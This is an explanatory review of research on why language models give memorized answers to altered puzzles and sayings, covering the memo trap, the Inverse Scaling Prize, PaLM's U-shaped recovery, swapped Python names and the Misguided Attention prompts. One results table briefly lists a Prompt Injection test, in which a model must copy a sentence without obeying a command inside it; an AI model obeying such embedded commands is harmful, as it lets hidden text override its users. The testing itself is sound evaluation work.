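# How model size and reasoning training change errors on altered dilemmas and puzzles

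## Memorized answers, model size and reasoning training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve many famous puzzles correctly. But when someone changes such a puzzle slightly, the models often give the answer to the original. In one altered puzzle, a man and a sheep need to cross a river, and their boat has room for one human and one animal, so they can cross together in one trip. The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) noted in *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of such puzzles, that most models described several trips back and forth, and that some answers included precautions against the man eating the sheep.

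The extra trips come from an older puzzle, in which a traveller must cross a river with a wolf, a goat and some cabbages. His boat holds only himself and one of the three, and he cannot leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbages. Science News' *Have you heard the one about an itinerant entertainer* retells the solution, which takes seven trips: he takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbages over, returns alone and takes the goat over. With one sheep and a boat big enough for everybody, six of those trips are unnecessary.

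Other writers reported the same error. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* described solutions with five crossings for a farmer and two chickens who all fit in the boat. In June 2024 DailyAI put a one-farmer, one-sheep version to Meta AI, which called it a "classic puzzle" and got it wrong. A later case, in Global Nerdy's *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, doesn't involve a boat. The writer told ChatGPT 5 that a wolf had turned up at his riverside picnic with a goat and a cabbage, and the first step in the reply was to take the goat across the river. These are single answers, so they show that the error happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

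An *original* is the well-known puzzle, riddle or dilemma in its usual wording. An *altered version* makes a small change to the original that changes the correct answer. The change need not make the problem easier. In the original Monty Hall problem, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors, the contestant picks a door, and the host opens another that he knows has no car. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. One altered version in *Misguided Attention* hides two cars and a donkey, and the host reveals a car. If he again knows what is behind each door, the contestant should keep the first door, because it has a car behind it two times in three. cpldcpu reports that most models instead worked out a strategy for winning the donkey.

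A *trivialized version* of a puzzle or dilemma is one altered so that the answer is obvious. Examples are the sheep in the boat and a runaway trolley heading for five people who are already dead, with one living person on the side track. A *memorized-answer error* is a response to an altered version that gives the original's answer or solution steps. Wrong answers can also come from other mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, and a correct final answer can follow steps recited from the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, therefore checked both right and wrong answers for material carried over from the original.

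### Four things that can differ

Whether better models make fewer of these errors depends on what makes them better. Models can differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and in the amount of text they learned from, which researchers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models have also had *reasoning training*, which teaches them to write a long chain of thought before answering. The same model can also think briefly or at length, which changes its *test-time compute*, the computation it uses to produce an answer. *Scale* covers parameters and training computation, but not thinking time.

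New releases usually change several of these at once, which makes the effects easy to confuse. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of the first Harry Potter book various models had memorized. They gave each model 50 tokens of the book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Passages where this probability was at least 1% covered 25% of the book for Meta's Llama 1 with 65 billion parameters, and 91% for its later Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Both models had the book in their training text. The small difference in size cannot plausibly explain the gap, so the cause must be something else in the training.

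*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison by varying one thing at a time. Its models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with chosen passages planted in the text up to 256 times. When the number of copies was the same, models trained on more text memorized a passage less strongly. More training text can therefore weaken memorization, but I don't expect this to help much with famous puzzles, because a larger collection of web text also contains more copies of them.

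### Why a famous text comes out

Training begins with next-word prediction, which raises the probability the model gives to the word that actually follows each stretch of text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, so exact repetition is normally very unlikely. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token passage has about a 0.5% chance of being repeated if each token has a probability of 90%, and about a 60% chance if each has 99%. When a riddle appears on thousands of web pages, training repeatedly raises the probability of each of its words. An altered version shares nearly all its words with the original, so the most probable continuation may well be the old solution. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found a direct sign of this in *The Riddle Riddle*, where they gave nine models the first 40% of 30 riddles and asked for the rest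 word for word. When a model had memorized a riddle more fully, its odds of solving that riddle were higher (by a factor of 1.43) and its odds of solving the altered version were lower (by a factor of 0.76).

### How reasoning training works

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, but the company kept its training details private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a next-word predictor, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and prompted it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model produced 16 attempts at each question. A simple program then checked the final answers by comparing mathematical results with known solutions or running code on test cases. It also gave credit for following the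 required layout.

To score each attempt, the procedure subtracts the average reward for the group of 16 from the attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The right ones then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The training makes every word of the right attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone grading the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 such steps, with 32 questions in each, the first model, R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, including training on written examples and on human preferences.

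### The rival predictions

Larger models store more of their training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from their own training text, in a sample that favored often-repeated passages. A tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages the models completed exactly. One of these models completed 40% of the passages, while a similarly sized model trained on other text completed about 6%, so better guessing does not explain the increase. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) reports the same growth in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found that larger models were especially good at storing rarer sequences.

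If stored text causes the error, larger models should do worse on altered versions. Researchers call such a decline *inverse scaling* and found it on the memo trap, a task that asks for a famous saying with an unusual ending. But larger models also tend to follow instructions better, and solving an altered puzzle mostly requires reading it as written, which suggests that accuracy should rise with size. Both could be true over different ranges of model size. A small model may already have memorized a very common riddle, so further growth would add little to its memory of the riddle but still improve its reading of the altered version. Accuracy would then fall and later recover, a pattern known as *U-shaped scaling*. The memorization studies cannot settle this because they measure word-for-word recall, not how often a model answers from memory instead of from the question as written.

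Reasoning training also has opposing effects. A model that writes out a puzzle's conditions may notice that one has changed, and checking its work gives it another chance to notice. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of improvement. Older models were much better at common tasks than at rare variants of them, while o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% correct) about as well as from the first (100%). The probability of the text still affected o1, though less than it had affected older models. On a simple cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% when the decoded message was a probable piece of text to 47% when it was an improbable one.

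Longer thinking can also lead a model back to a familiar solution. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers so that the rabbits are permanently infertile. An ordinary model (one without reasoning training, or with its thinking switched off) correctly concluded that the population stays constant. A reasoning model decided that the infertility must be temporary and calculated the usual growth. The training reward may encourage this. If most practice questions are standard problems, the standard method is usually rewarded, and a habit of explaining away odd wording goes unpenalized. This explanation is conjecture, since Jang and colleagues do not identify which part of the training is responsible.

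### What a fair test needs

A test of altered versions needs the originals as a control. Without them, a low score could just mean that the model is bad at puzzles. The originals can also show the harm done by a change that helps on altered versions. When Jang and colleagues cut a model's thinking short, it did better on altered mathematics problems but worse on the originals. Testing only the altered problems would have suggested that less thinking is better in general. Only the originals can show *overcorrection*, where a model treats an unaltered classic as if someone had altered it.

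A model that solves the original puzzle but fails the altered version might find the altered logic hard for some reason unrelated to the original. Rewording the altered puzzle while keeping its logic tests for this. Malek and colleagues turned an altered puzzle about chameleons that change color into one about football fans who change clubs. If a model solves the football version but not the chameleon version, its error on the chameleons is probably due to the puzzle's resemblance to the famous text.

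Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Fascendini and colleagues asked each model each question ten times, and Jang and colleagues took 16 samples per question in their main experiments. The average share of single attempts that are correct is called *pass@1*, so 12 right answers out of 16 give a pass@1 of 75%. Repeating questions does not make up for a shortage of puzzles. The 80 altered puzzles in the set from Jang and colleagues come from only ten underlying ideas, so one badly chosen idea can change the result considerably.

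The hardest requirement to meet is a *model pair* that differs in only one respect. For size, that means models from one family with the same training text. For reasoning, the cleanest comparison switches the *thinking mode* of a single model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on and off while its parameters stay the same. But the model has had reasoning training in both conditions, so this comparison measures the effect of thinking while answering and provides little evidence about the effect of the training. Measuring the effect of training requires two models developed from the same base model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but the extra stages in R1's training make that effect hard to isolate. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which Jang and colleagues also compare, are even less closely matched, since OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either.

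## 2022–2023: larger models and the memo trap

By 2022, larger language models had beaten smaller ones on a wide range of tests. Researchers could predict how much a model's errors in next-word prediction would fall as its parameters, training text and computation grew. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, suspected that larger models did worse on some tasks. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, which may hurt its performance when a user asks for something people rarely write. To find such tasks, they ran a public contest in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize.

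### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Each entry consisted of at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the failure mattered, and a graph of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organizers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.

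Contestants could try their questions on GPT-3 while writing them, so their questions might have exploited quirks of that model family. To guard against this, the organizers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Crowd workers answered a sample from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so the questions were fair and mostly easy for people. But the contest rewarded declining scores, so the 11 winners can't show how common such declines are.

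The contest covered models from 1.6 million to 280 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and one Anthropic series were trained only to predict the next word. Three more series had extra training to make them useful assistants. OpenAI's FeedME models learned from model-written answers that people had rated highly. A second Anthropic series learned to imitate a model instructed to act as a helpful chatbot, and a third was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. After the contest, the organizers added results for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM.

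Their graphs show accuracy against training computation, which can rise with the number of parameters or the amount of training text. The GPT-3 models all learned from the same amount of text, as did the models in Anthropic's basic series. A decline in accuracy within either family is therefore an effect of the number of parameters, so pairs of models from the same family are good for studying the effect of size.

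### How the memo trap works

Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu of the University of Washington submitted the memo trap, a set of 936 questions. One asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar saying ends in "fonder", so a model that continues from memory gets the question wrong. In one part of the test, the prompt asks for a positive statement, but the memorized text is harmful, such as a racist Jim Crow law.

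The man-and-sheep puzzle takes a little reasoning about boats, but in the memo trap the instruction gives the answer. Crowd workers agreed with the official answer on every memo-trap question they checked, so a model's errors probably don't come from difficult logic. However, the test has no control to check whether a model can finish the original saying, and a model that never memorized the saying can't fall into the trap.

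The models did not write their own answers. The organizers supplied two endings for each question and scored the probabilities that the model gave them:

1. Compute the probability of each ending after the prompt. If an ending has several tokens, such as a word and a period, multiply their probabilities.
2. Divide each of the two results by their sum, so that the two shares add up to one.
3. Count the question as correct if the requested ending has the larger share.
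4. Report the percentage of correct questions as the accuracy. Random guessing gives about 50%.

They also computed a *loss*, the negative logarithm of the requested ending's share, averaged over the questions. Loss is lower when a model gives the requested ending a larger share, so it can change even when accuracy does not.

The following example uses invented probabilities for one small and one large model.

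| | Small model (invented) | Large model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "heavy." | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| Probability of "fonder." | 0.0003 | 0.54 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0007 | 0.60 |
| Share of "heavy." | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Share of "fonder." | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Result | correct | wrong |
| Loss | 0.56 | 2.30 |

The large model gives "heavy." 150 times the probability that the small model does, yet only the small model is marked correct. The small model has neither memorized the saying nor understood the instruction. It gives more than 99.9% of its probability to other continuations, and its choice between the two endings is nearly random. A high score from a small model may therefore mean very little, but when accuracy falls below 50%, the model must be favoring the familiar endings.

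McKenzie and colleagues mention another weakness of the format. A model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending that still finishes with "heavy". They suggest closing each option with a period to rule this out. Their printed example already has those periods, so the objection may apply to only some of the questions.

### Falling scores in nearly every family

Memo-trap accuracy fell with each increase in scale in every model family except OPT and PaLM. OPT's accuracy fluctuated slightly and rose a little at the largest sizes, while PaLM's rose a little at the very largest. Both still started above 50% and finished below it. The curves were similar across four companies' models, which suggests that the decline doesn't depend on one particular collection of training text.

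Training models to follow instructions did not reverse the trend, even though the memo trap is a failure to follow an instruction. The FeedME models and both of Anthropic's assistant series declined too. On a related task called Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its spelling or grammar, the decline was even steeper in the FeedME and RLHF models. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's assistants than for OpenAI's because the organizers gave Anthropic's assistants plain text instead of the dialogue format used in their training. The organizers acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

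OpenAI sent the organizers scores on five of the tasks for GPT-4 and for an early version with RLHF. Both models did well on three tasks and had mixed results on a fourth. On the memo trap, both scored below 50%, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, so whatever had improved it on the other tasks had not helped on this one. The organizers had no further details about either model, so these scores can't be plotted against model size or computation.

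The organizers also put solved examples in the prompt, up to 72 for models that could read that much text. With Anthropic's basic series, the examples raised memo-trap accuracy at every size, but accuracy still did not rise steadily with scale. The examples helped more on some other tasks, where inverse scaling became U-shaped scaling or steady improvement.

### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues grouped the 11 tasks by the suspected cause of the errors. They put the memo trap under *strong prior*, where a model relies on text it learned in training over the information in the prompt. The same group includes Redefine, in which a model must, for example, give the first digit of π after being told that π equals 462. A larger model has learned the usual meaning more thoroughly, which makes that meaning harder to override.

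*Unwanted imitation* covers errors that models copy from people. The example is the Modus Tollens task, named after a rule of logic. Under this rule, if John having a pet would mean he has a dog, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. People often misapply the rule, and their mistakes may be in the training text. The task is flawed because the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without using any logic, and a small drop in the probability it gives that word can reduce its score to zero.

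The third cause is a *distractor task*, an easier problem that resembles the real one. In the organizers' example from NeQA, the question is what a beagle is *not*, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the question format and guesses, while a somewhat better model can but misses the "not", so it reliably picks "dog".

Finally, *spurious few-shot* tasks contain correct but misleading examples. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In all the solved examples, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. The last question has a bad bet that wins, so a model that learned to judge bets by their outcomes gets it wrong.

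These categories are interpretations, since the contest measured only how scores changed with scale. Strong priors and distractor tasks are especially hard to tell apart. Reciting a famous saying is also an easier task that resembles the real one, and another group of researchers described the memo trap that way. If reciting the saying is a distractor task, a sufficiently capable model should eventually manage the real one. If the errors come from a strong prior, McKenzie and colleagues thought larger models might either learn when to pay more attention to the prompt or be influenced ever more strongly by their training text.

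### PaLM's partial recovery

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using the prize's own prompts and scoring. The largest was much bigger than any model in the original contest and took almost five times as much computation to train. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks and improved throughout on one. They judged that it still got worse on the other four. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, which has only a loss.

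| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous text in a new way | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, errors included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
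| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that helps answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | inverse |
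| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | positive |

Most of the recoveries were incomplete. Of the six U-shaped tasks, only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect had better scores at 540 billion parameters than at 1 billion. McKenzie and colleagues noted the incomplete recovery on the memo trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction. Some labels are also judgment calls, since Prompt Injection counts as inverse even though its loss improved slightly at the end.

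The final rise of nine percentage points on the memo trap is probably real, because with 936 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But only one model shows the rise, and the largest PaLM still favored the familiar ending on about 60% of the questions.

The initial fall in PaLM's scores is harder to interpret because the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, according to figures from Wei and colleagues. The 21-point drop between the two smallest models therefore combines the effects of more parameters and nearly twenty times as much text. Among the three models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy hardly changed from 8 to 62 billion parameters and then rose. PaLM alone gives little evidence that adding parameters makes the memo trap worse. GPT-3 and Anthropic's basic series give much better evidence, because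 their accuracy fell while the amount of text stayed the same.

To explain the U shape, Wei and colleagues extended the idea of a distractor task to all the prize tasks. In the memo trap, the distractor is repeating the quote, and the real task is changing its ending as instructed. Small models can do neither and score near chance. Medium-sized models can recite the quote, which lowers their accuracy. Large models can both recite it and follow the instruction, so their accuracy begins to recover. The researchers call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring the distractor task separately would not show whether the hypothesis is right, because the ability to do one task may affect performance on the other.

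### One example, or a few lines of reasoning

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could help. In one version, they put a single solved question, drawn at random from the same task, before each test question. In another, every test question followed the same handwritten example. In the last version, that fixed example included a few sentences of reasoning before its answer, so that the model would also write out its reasoning. Researchers call this *chain-of-thought prompting*. It asks for reasoning in the prompt, whereas the reasoning training behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1 builds it into the model. These are PaLM's accuracies on the memo trap, in percent:

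| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| One random example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| One fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Same fixed example, with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

A single random example raised the largest model from 40.2% to 57.8%. Choosing a different example had an even larger effect on the 62-billion-parameter model, which went from 44.1% to 69.7%. No increase in PaLM's size helped that much under the original prompt. The model evidently had some ability to follow the instruction, which the plain prompt did not bring out. An example may work partly by warning the model that the expected ending is wrong. That makes the test easier than asking the question without an example, as a user would.

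Reasoning raised the accuracy of the three larger models by a further 17 to 24 points, but the scoring also changed, so the results are not fully comparable. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model had to write its answer, and a program checked for an exact match, so guessing between two options no longer guaranteed about 50%. This helps explain the smallest model's score of 4.5%, since it probably could not produce usable reasoning. The scoring change is unlikely to explain the larger models' gains, because requiring an exact answer is stricter.

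Among the other tasks, the four that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat when the prompt included one random example. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning to that example raised the largest model's accuracy on NeQA from 61.7% to 89.0%, but lowered it on Sig Figs from 72.8% to 32.5%. On the memo trap, written reasoning helped more than anything else the researchers tried.

### Getting worse during training

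Training makes a model more capable without changing its number of parameters. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) examined whether it also makes the model worse at the prize tasks. They used Pythia, a family of eight models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and EleutherAI had saved copies of each during training. The researchers tested eight copies of each model, the earliest saved after 4 billion tokens and the last at the end of training. This gave them 64 scores on each of 12 tasks: the ten multiple-choice prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

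A statistical model fitted for each task estimated the effects of model size, amount of training text, and their interaction. On the memo trap, all three effects were negative, each with a p-value below 0.001. Larger Pythia models did worse, and accuracy fell with longer training, more steeply in the larger models. The same pattern appeared in both versions of TruthfulQA, in Hindsight Neglect and in Pattern Match Suppression.

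This fits the idea that memorization causes the decline, although the study did not measure what the models had memorized. A model early in training has not yet memorized the sayings, and larger models memorize text faster. More training text weakened memorization in the Hubble experiments, but it lowered Pythia's accuracy on the memo trap, probably because the added text contained more copies of the sayings.

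The p-values probably overstate how certain this is, because eight copies of one model from a single training run are not independent of each other. Anthropic's basic models also behaved somewhat differently when McKenzie and colleagues followed them through training. The small ones improved on the memo trap, while the large ones improved at first and then declined. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, far below the 540 billion at which PaLM's accuracy turned upward, so Michaelov and Bergen's results don't show whether the decline would continue in much larger models. They do show that a model can lose accuracy on one task while training makes it better overall, so Michaelov and Bergen recommended retesting models after every update.

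### Swapped names in Python

The memo trap relies on exact wording that a model has read many times. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested whether a familiar convention could cause the same problem. In the programming language Python, `len` gives the length of a value and `print` displays a value. A programmer can swap the names with one line, `len, print = print, len`. After that, displaying the length of `x` requires `len(print(x))`, which looks backwards to anyone used to the normal names.

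The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each with a written description of what it does. They added a line above each function to swap two of the built-in names it used. As in the prize, they then compared the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations. One was the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and the other had the names exchanged to match the new line.

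Every model gave the original code, which was now wrong, a higher probability on every function, so accuracy was zero. Differences by size appeared only in the loss. In the GPT-3 and OPT families and in InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-trained series, larger models generally favored the wrong code more strongly. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialize in programming, changed little with size. OpenAI's Codex models seemed to improve with size, but there were only two. Google's FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

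The researchers could not get word probabilities from the chat models, so they showed them both programs and asked for the correct one. Guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's two Claude models scored between 10% and 18%, with the larger one doing better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored below 4%. In separate conversations, the researchers hinted at the solution over several rounds, but neither GPT-4 nor the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT found it.

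This extends the problem beyond famous quotations, since few of these functions can be as well known as a proverb. Some may still have appeared in the training text, in which case the model had been trained on the wrong option. The task is also harder than the memo trap because a model has to apply the exchange consistently throughout a piece of code. A failure could reflect difficulty in doing that as well as a tendency to use the usual names. The effect of scale is also hard to measure here because accuracy was uniformly zero and could not fall any further.

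### Memo-trap scores since 2023

Few researchers have published memo-trap scores for newer models, and most of those scores come from small open models. Researchers also use the dataset to test methods that make models rely more on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it on six models with at most 8 billion parameters. Such studies need access to a model's internals, which companies do not give for their leading systems.

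In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) found another case of inverse scaling, in the older GPT-Neo family. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate on instruction-following tasks than the 1.3 and 2.7 billion versions. The researchers attribute this mainly to strong priors. But their instruction-following category combines the memo trap with a second test, so the result doesn't isolate the memo trap.

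*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful later comparison of sizes. Meta's Llama 3 assistant scored 65.9% on the memo trap with 8 billion parameters and 68.5% with 70 billion. Both scores are well above 50%, which most large models had failed to reach in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The larger model did slightly better, so there is no inverse scaling here, but a nearly ninefold increase in size added less than three points.

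Gema and colleagues also raised the small Llama's score without further training. They switched off some of the parts that copy information from the prompt and measured how the model's word probabilities changed. Then they ran the intact model and boosted the words that had depended on those parts. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 65.9% to 74.1%, well above that of the unmodified 70-billion-parameter model. As with PaLM's prompts, the model already had some ability to use the instruction, but running it the normal way did not fully use that ability.

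*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a result that looks much worse. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the memorized ending on about 67% of the paper's memo-trap questions and the requested one on 30%. But the researchers scored the text the model wrote rather than its preference between two endings. They also selected their questions, and the model completed every selected saying correctly when it wasn't told to change the ending. Removing unfamiliar sayings makes the test harder, because only familiar ones can trap the model. The score therefore doesn't mean that Llama got worse between versions 3 and 3.1. It does suggest that the prize's scoring, which gives a model credit for sayings it never learned, can make the error look rarer than it is.

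Lou and colleagues used questions about facts, not sayings, to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answers based on memory from answers based on the prompt. Pushing the model toward the prompt along this direction raised the share of requested endings from 30% to 53%. The same adjustment worked for both facts and sayings, which suggests that the memo trap is part of a broader conflict between memorized information and information in the prompt.

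Tests of bigger models on related material measure other things. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) tests models of up to 400 billion parameters on ProverbIT, a set of Italian proverbs. Each proverb comes with four false endings and a fifth option, that none of them is right. Remembering the proverb helps here, because a model can use it to reject the false endings. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the prize tasks on reasoning models with longer thinking. On the memo trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. The main gap is that no recent family of ordinary models has been tested on the memo trap across a wide range of sizes.

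### Expectations at the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, researchers agreed that larger models could do worse on tasks where an instruction conflicts with familiar text, but disagreed about whether still larger models would fix this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the most pessimistic, concluded that models depend on shallow regularities in their training text, and that greater size alone would not give them a deeper understanding of code. Wei and colleagues thought that scale combined with better prompts could fix the problem. McKenzie and colleagues expected many of the declines to reverse eventually, but saw no way to predict the model size at which this would happen, and warned that some improvements might reverse too.

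On the memo trap, the evidence that scale helped came from the largest PaLM model, which had recovered about nine points but was still below chance. GPT-4 was a strong counterexample, though its size was unknown. Prompts that made a model write out its reasoning had produced much larger gains. But someone had to write a suitable example by hand for each task, and as Wei and colleagues pointed out, most people who use a language model just ask their question.

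## 2024: large chat models fail simple variants, and o1 arrives

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered more than 90% of the questions in GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school math word problems. Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, gave both models 30 questions meant to be easy for an average adult. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38% and Claude 3 Opus 35%, while 14 people who took the same quiz online averaged 86%.

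### Six horses and a host who opens no door

Twelve of the 30 questions imitate popular puzzles, with a change that makes them much easier. In a well-known interview question, the solver must find the three fastest of 25 horses on a track that fits five. Williams and Huckle ask for the best way to find the fastest of six horses and mention no limit on the track, so all six can run at once. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus split the horses into groups of three and planned several rounds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro added the condition that the six horses couldn't race at the same time.

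In an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, the host never opens a door. He only asks whether the contestant wants to switch from door 1 to door 2, so each door still has one chance in three of hiding the prize and switching gains nothing. Claude 3 Opus identified the question as the Monty Hall problem and recommended switching.

The other 18 questions test skills such as spatial reasoning, counting and word use. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, placed Edinburgh to the left of someone in London who is facing west. Such errors may have nothing to do with memorized puzzles, but the published averages combine them with the errors on the puzzles.

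Williams and Huckle collected one answer per question from each of seven models in April 2024 and graded the answers blind. A correct answer earned 100% if the reasoning was sound and 60% if it was wrong. A response with a wrong answer anywhere in it earned at most 40%. In a second experiment, the models asked clarifying questions and received relevant replies before answering.

| Model | First answers | 95% interval | After clarifying questions |
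|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 23–55% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 21–52% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 15–45% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 28% | 15–42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 14–43% | 47% |
| Mistral 8x22B | 20% | 7–34% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16% | 6–29% | 17% |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of these models. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of the models failed it. They found the Monty Hall version by asking GPT-4 Turbo to suggest puzzles it might get wrong. The average rose from about 28% to 39% in the second experiment, but a reply to a clarifying question can point out the condition that a model has overlooked.

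Williams and Huckle also did not test the original puzzles. A year later, Malek and colleagues tested both versions and found that leading models did very well on the originals but tended to fail trivialized ones. Around the same time, UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025) reported that most ordinary models still struggled with many of the 30 questions. The lab criticized reasoning models for taking too long to answer.

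### The Misguided Attention prompts

*Misguided Attention*, cpldcpu's collection of altered puzzles, dates from May 2024, the same month that Williams and Huckle published their questions. Contributors take a famous puzzle, riddle or thought experiment and remove, reverse or add a condition, which can make the problem trivial or impossible. In the original bridge puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a dark bridge must all get across within 17 minutes. They have one torch, only two can cross at a time, and the best plan takes exactly 17 minutes. One altered version slows the 2-minute walker to 3 minutes but keeps the limit. The best plan then takes 20 minutes, so the correct answer is that they can't do it. In another version the bridge holds all four, so they can walk across together in 10 minutes.

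The jug prompts are based on puzzles that ask for an amount neither jug holds. One prompt offers a 6-liter and a 12-liter jug and asks for exactly 6 liters, so filling the smaller jug is enough. Another asks for 4 liters from the same two jugs, which is impossible because filling, emptying and pouring between them yields only multiples of 6 liters. In November 2024 cpldcpu noted that no model had yet answered the 4-liter prompt properly. By January 2025 cpldcpu had revised the note to say that most models tried various combinations without working out whether a solution existed.

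The two-door prompt alters a riddle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The prisoner normally has to find a single question that reveals the safe door. In the altered version, the safe door is unlocked and has a large exit sign above it, and the prompt says the prisoner may just leave. Almost all models questioned a guard anyway.

The January 2025 version of the collection adds a disguised copy of the inverse Monty Hall problem, which has two cars and a donkey. In the copy, a rabbit chooses among three holes, one with a fox and two with carrots, and a god reveals carrots in one of the other holes. The rabbit should keep its first choice for the same reason the contestant should. Comparing answers to the two prompts could show how much of the error comes from the game-show wording, but cpldcpu reports no such comparison.

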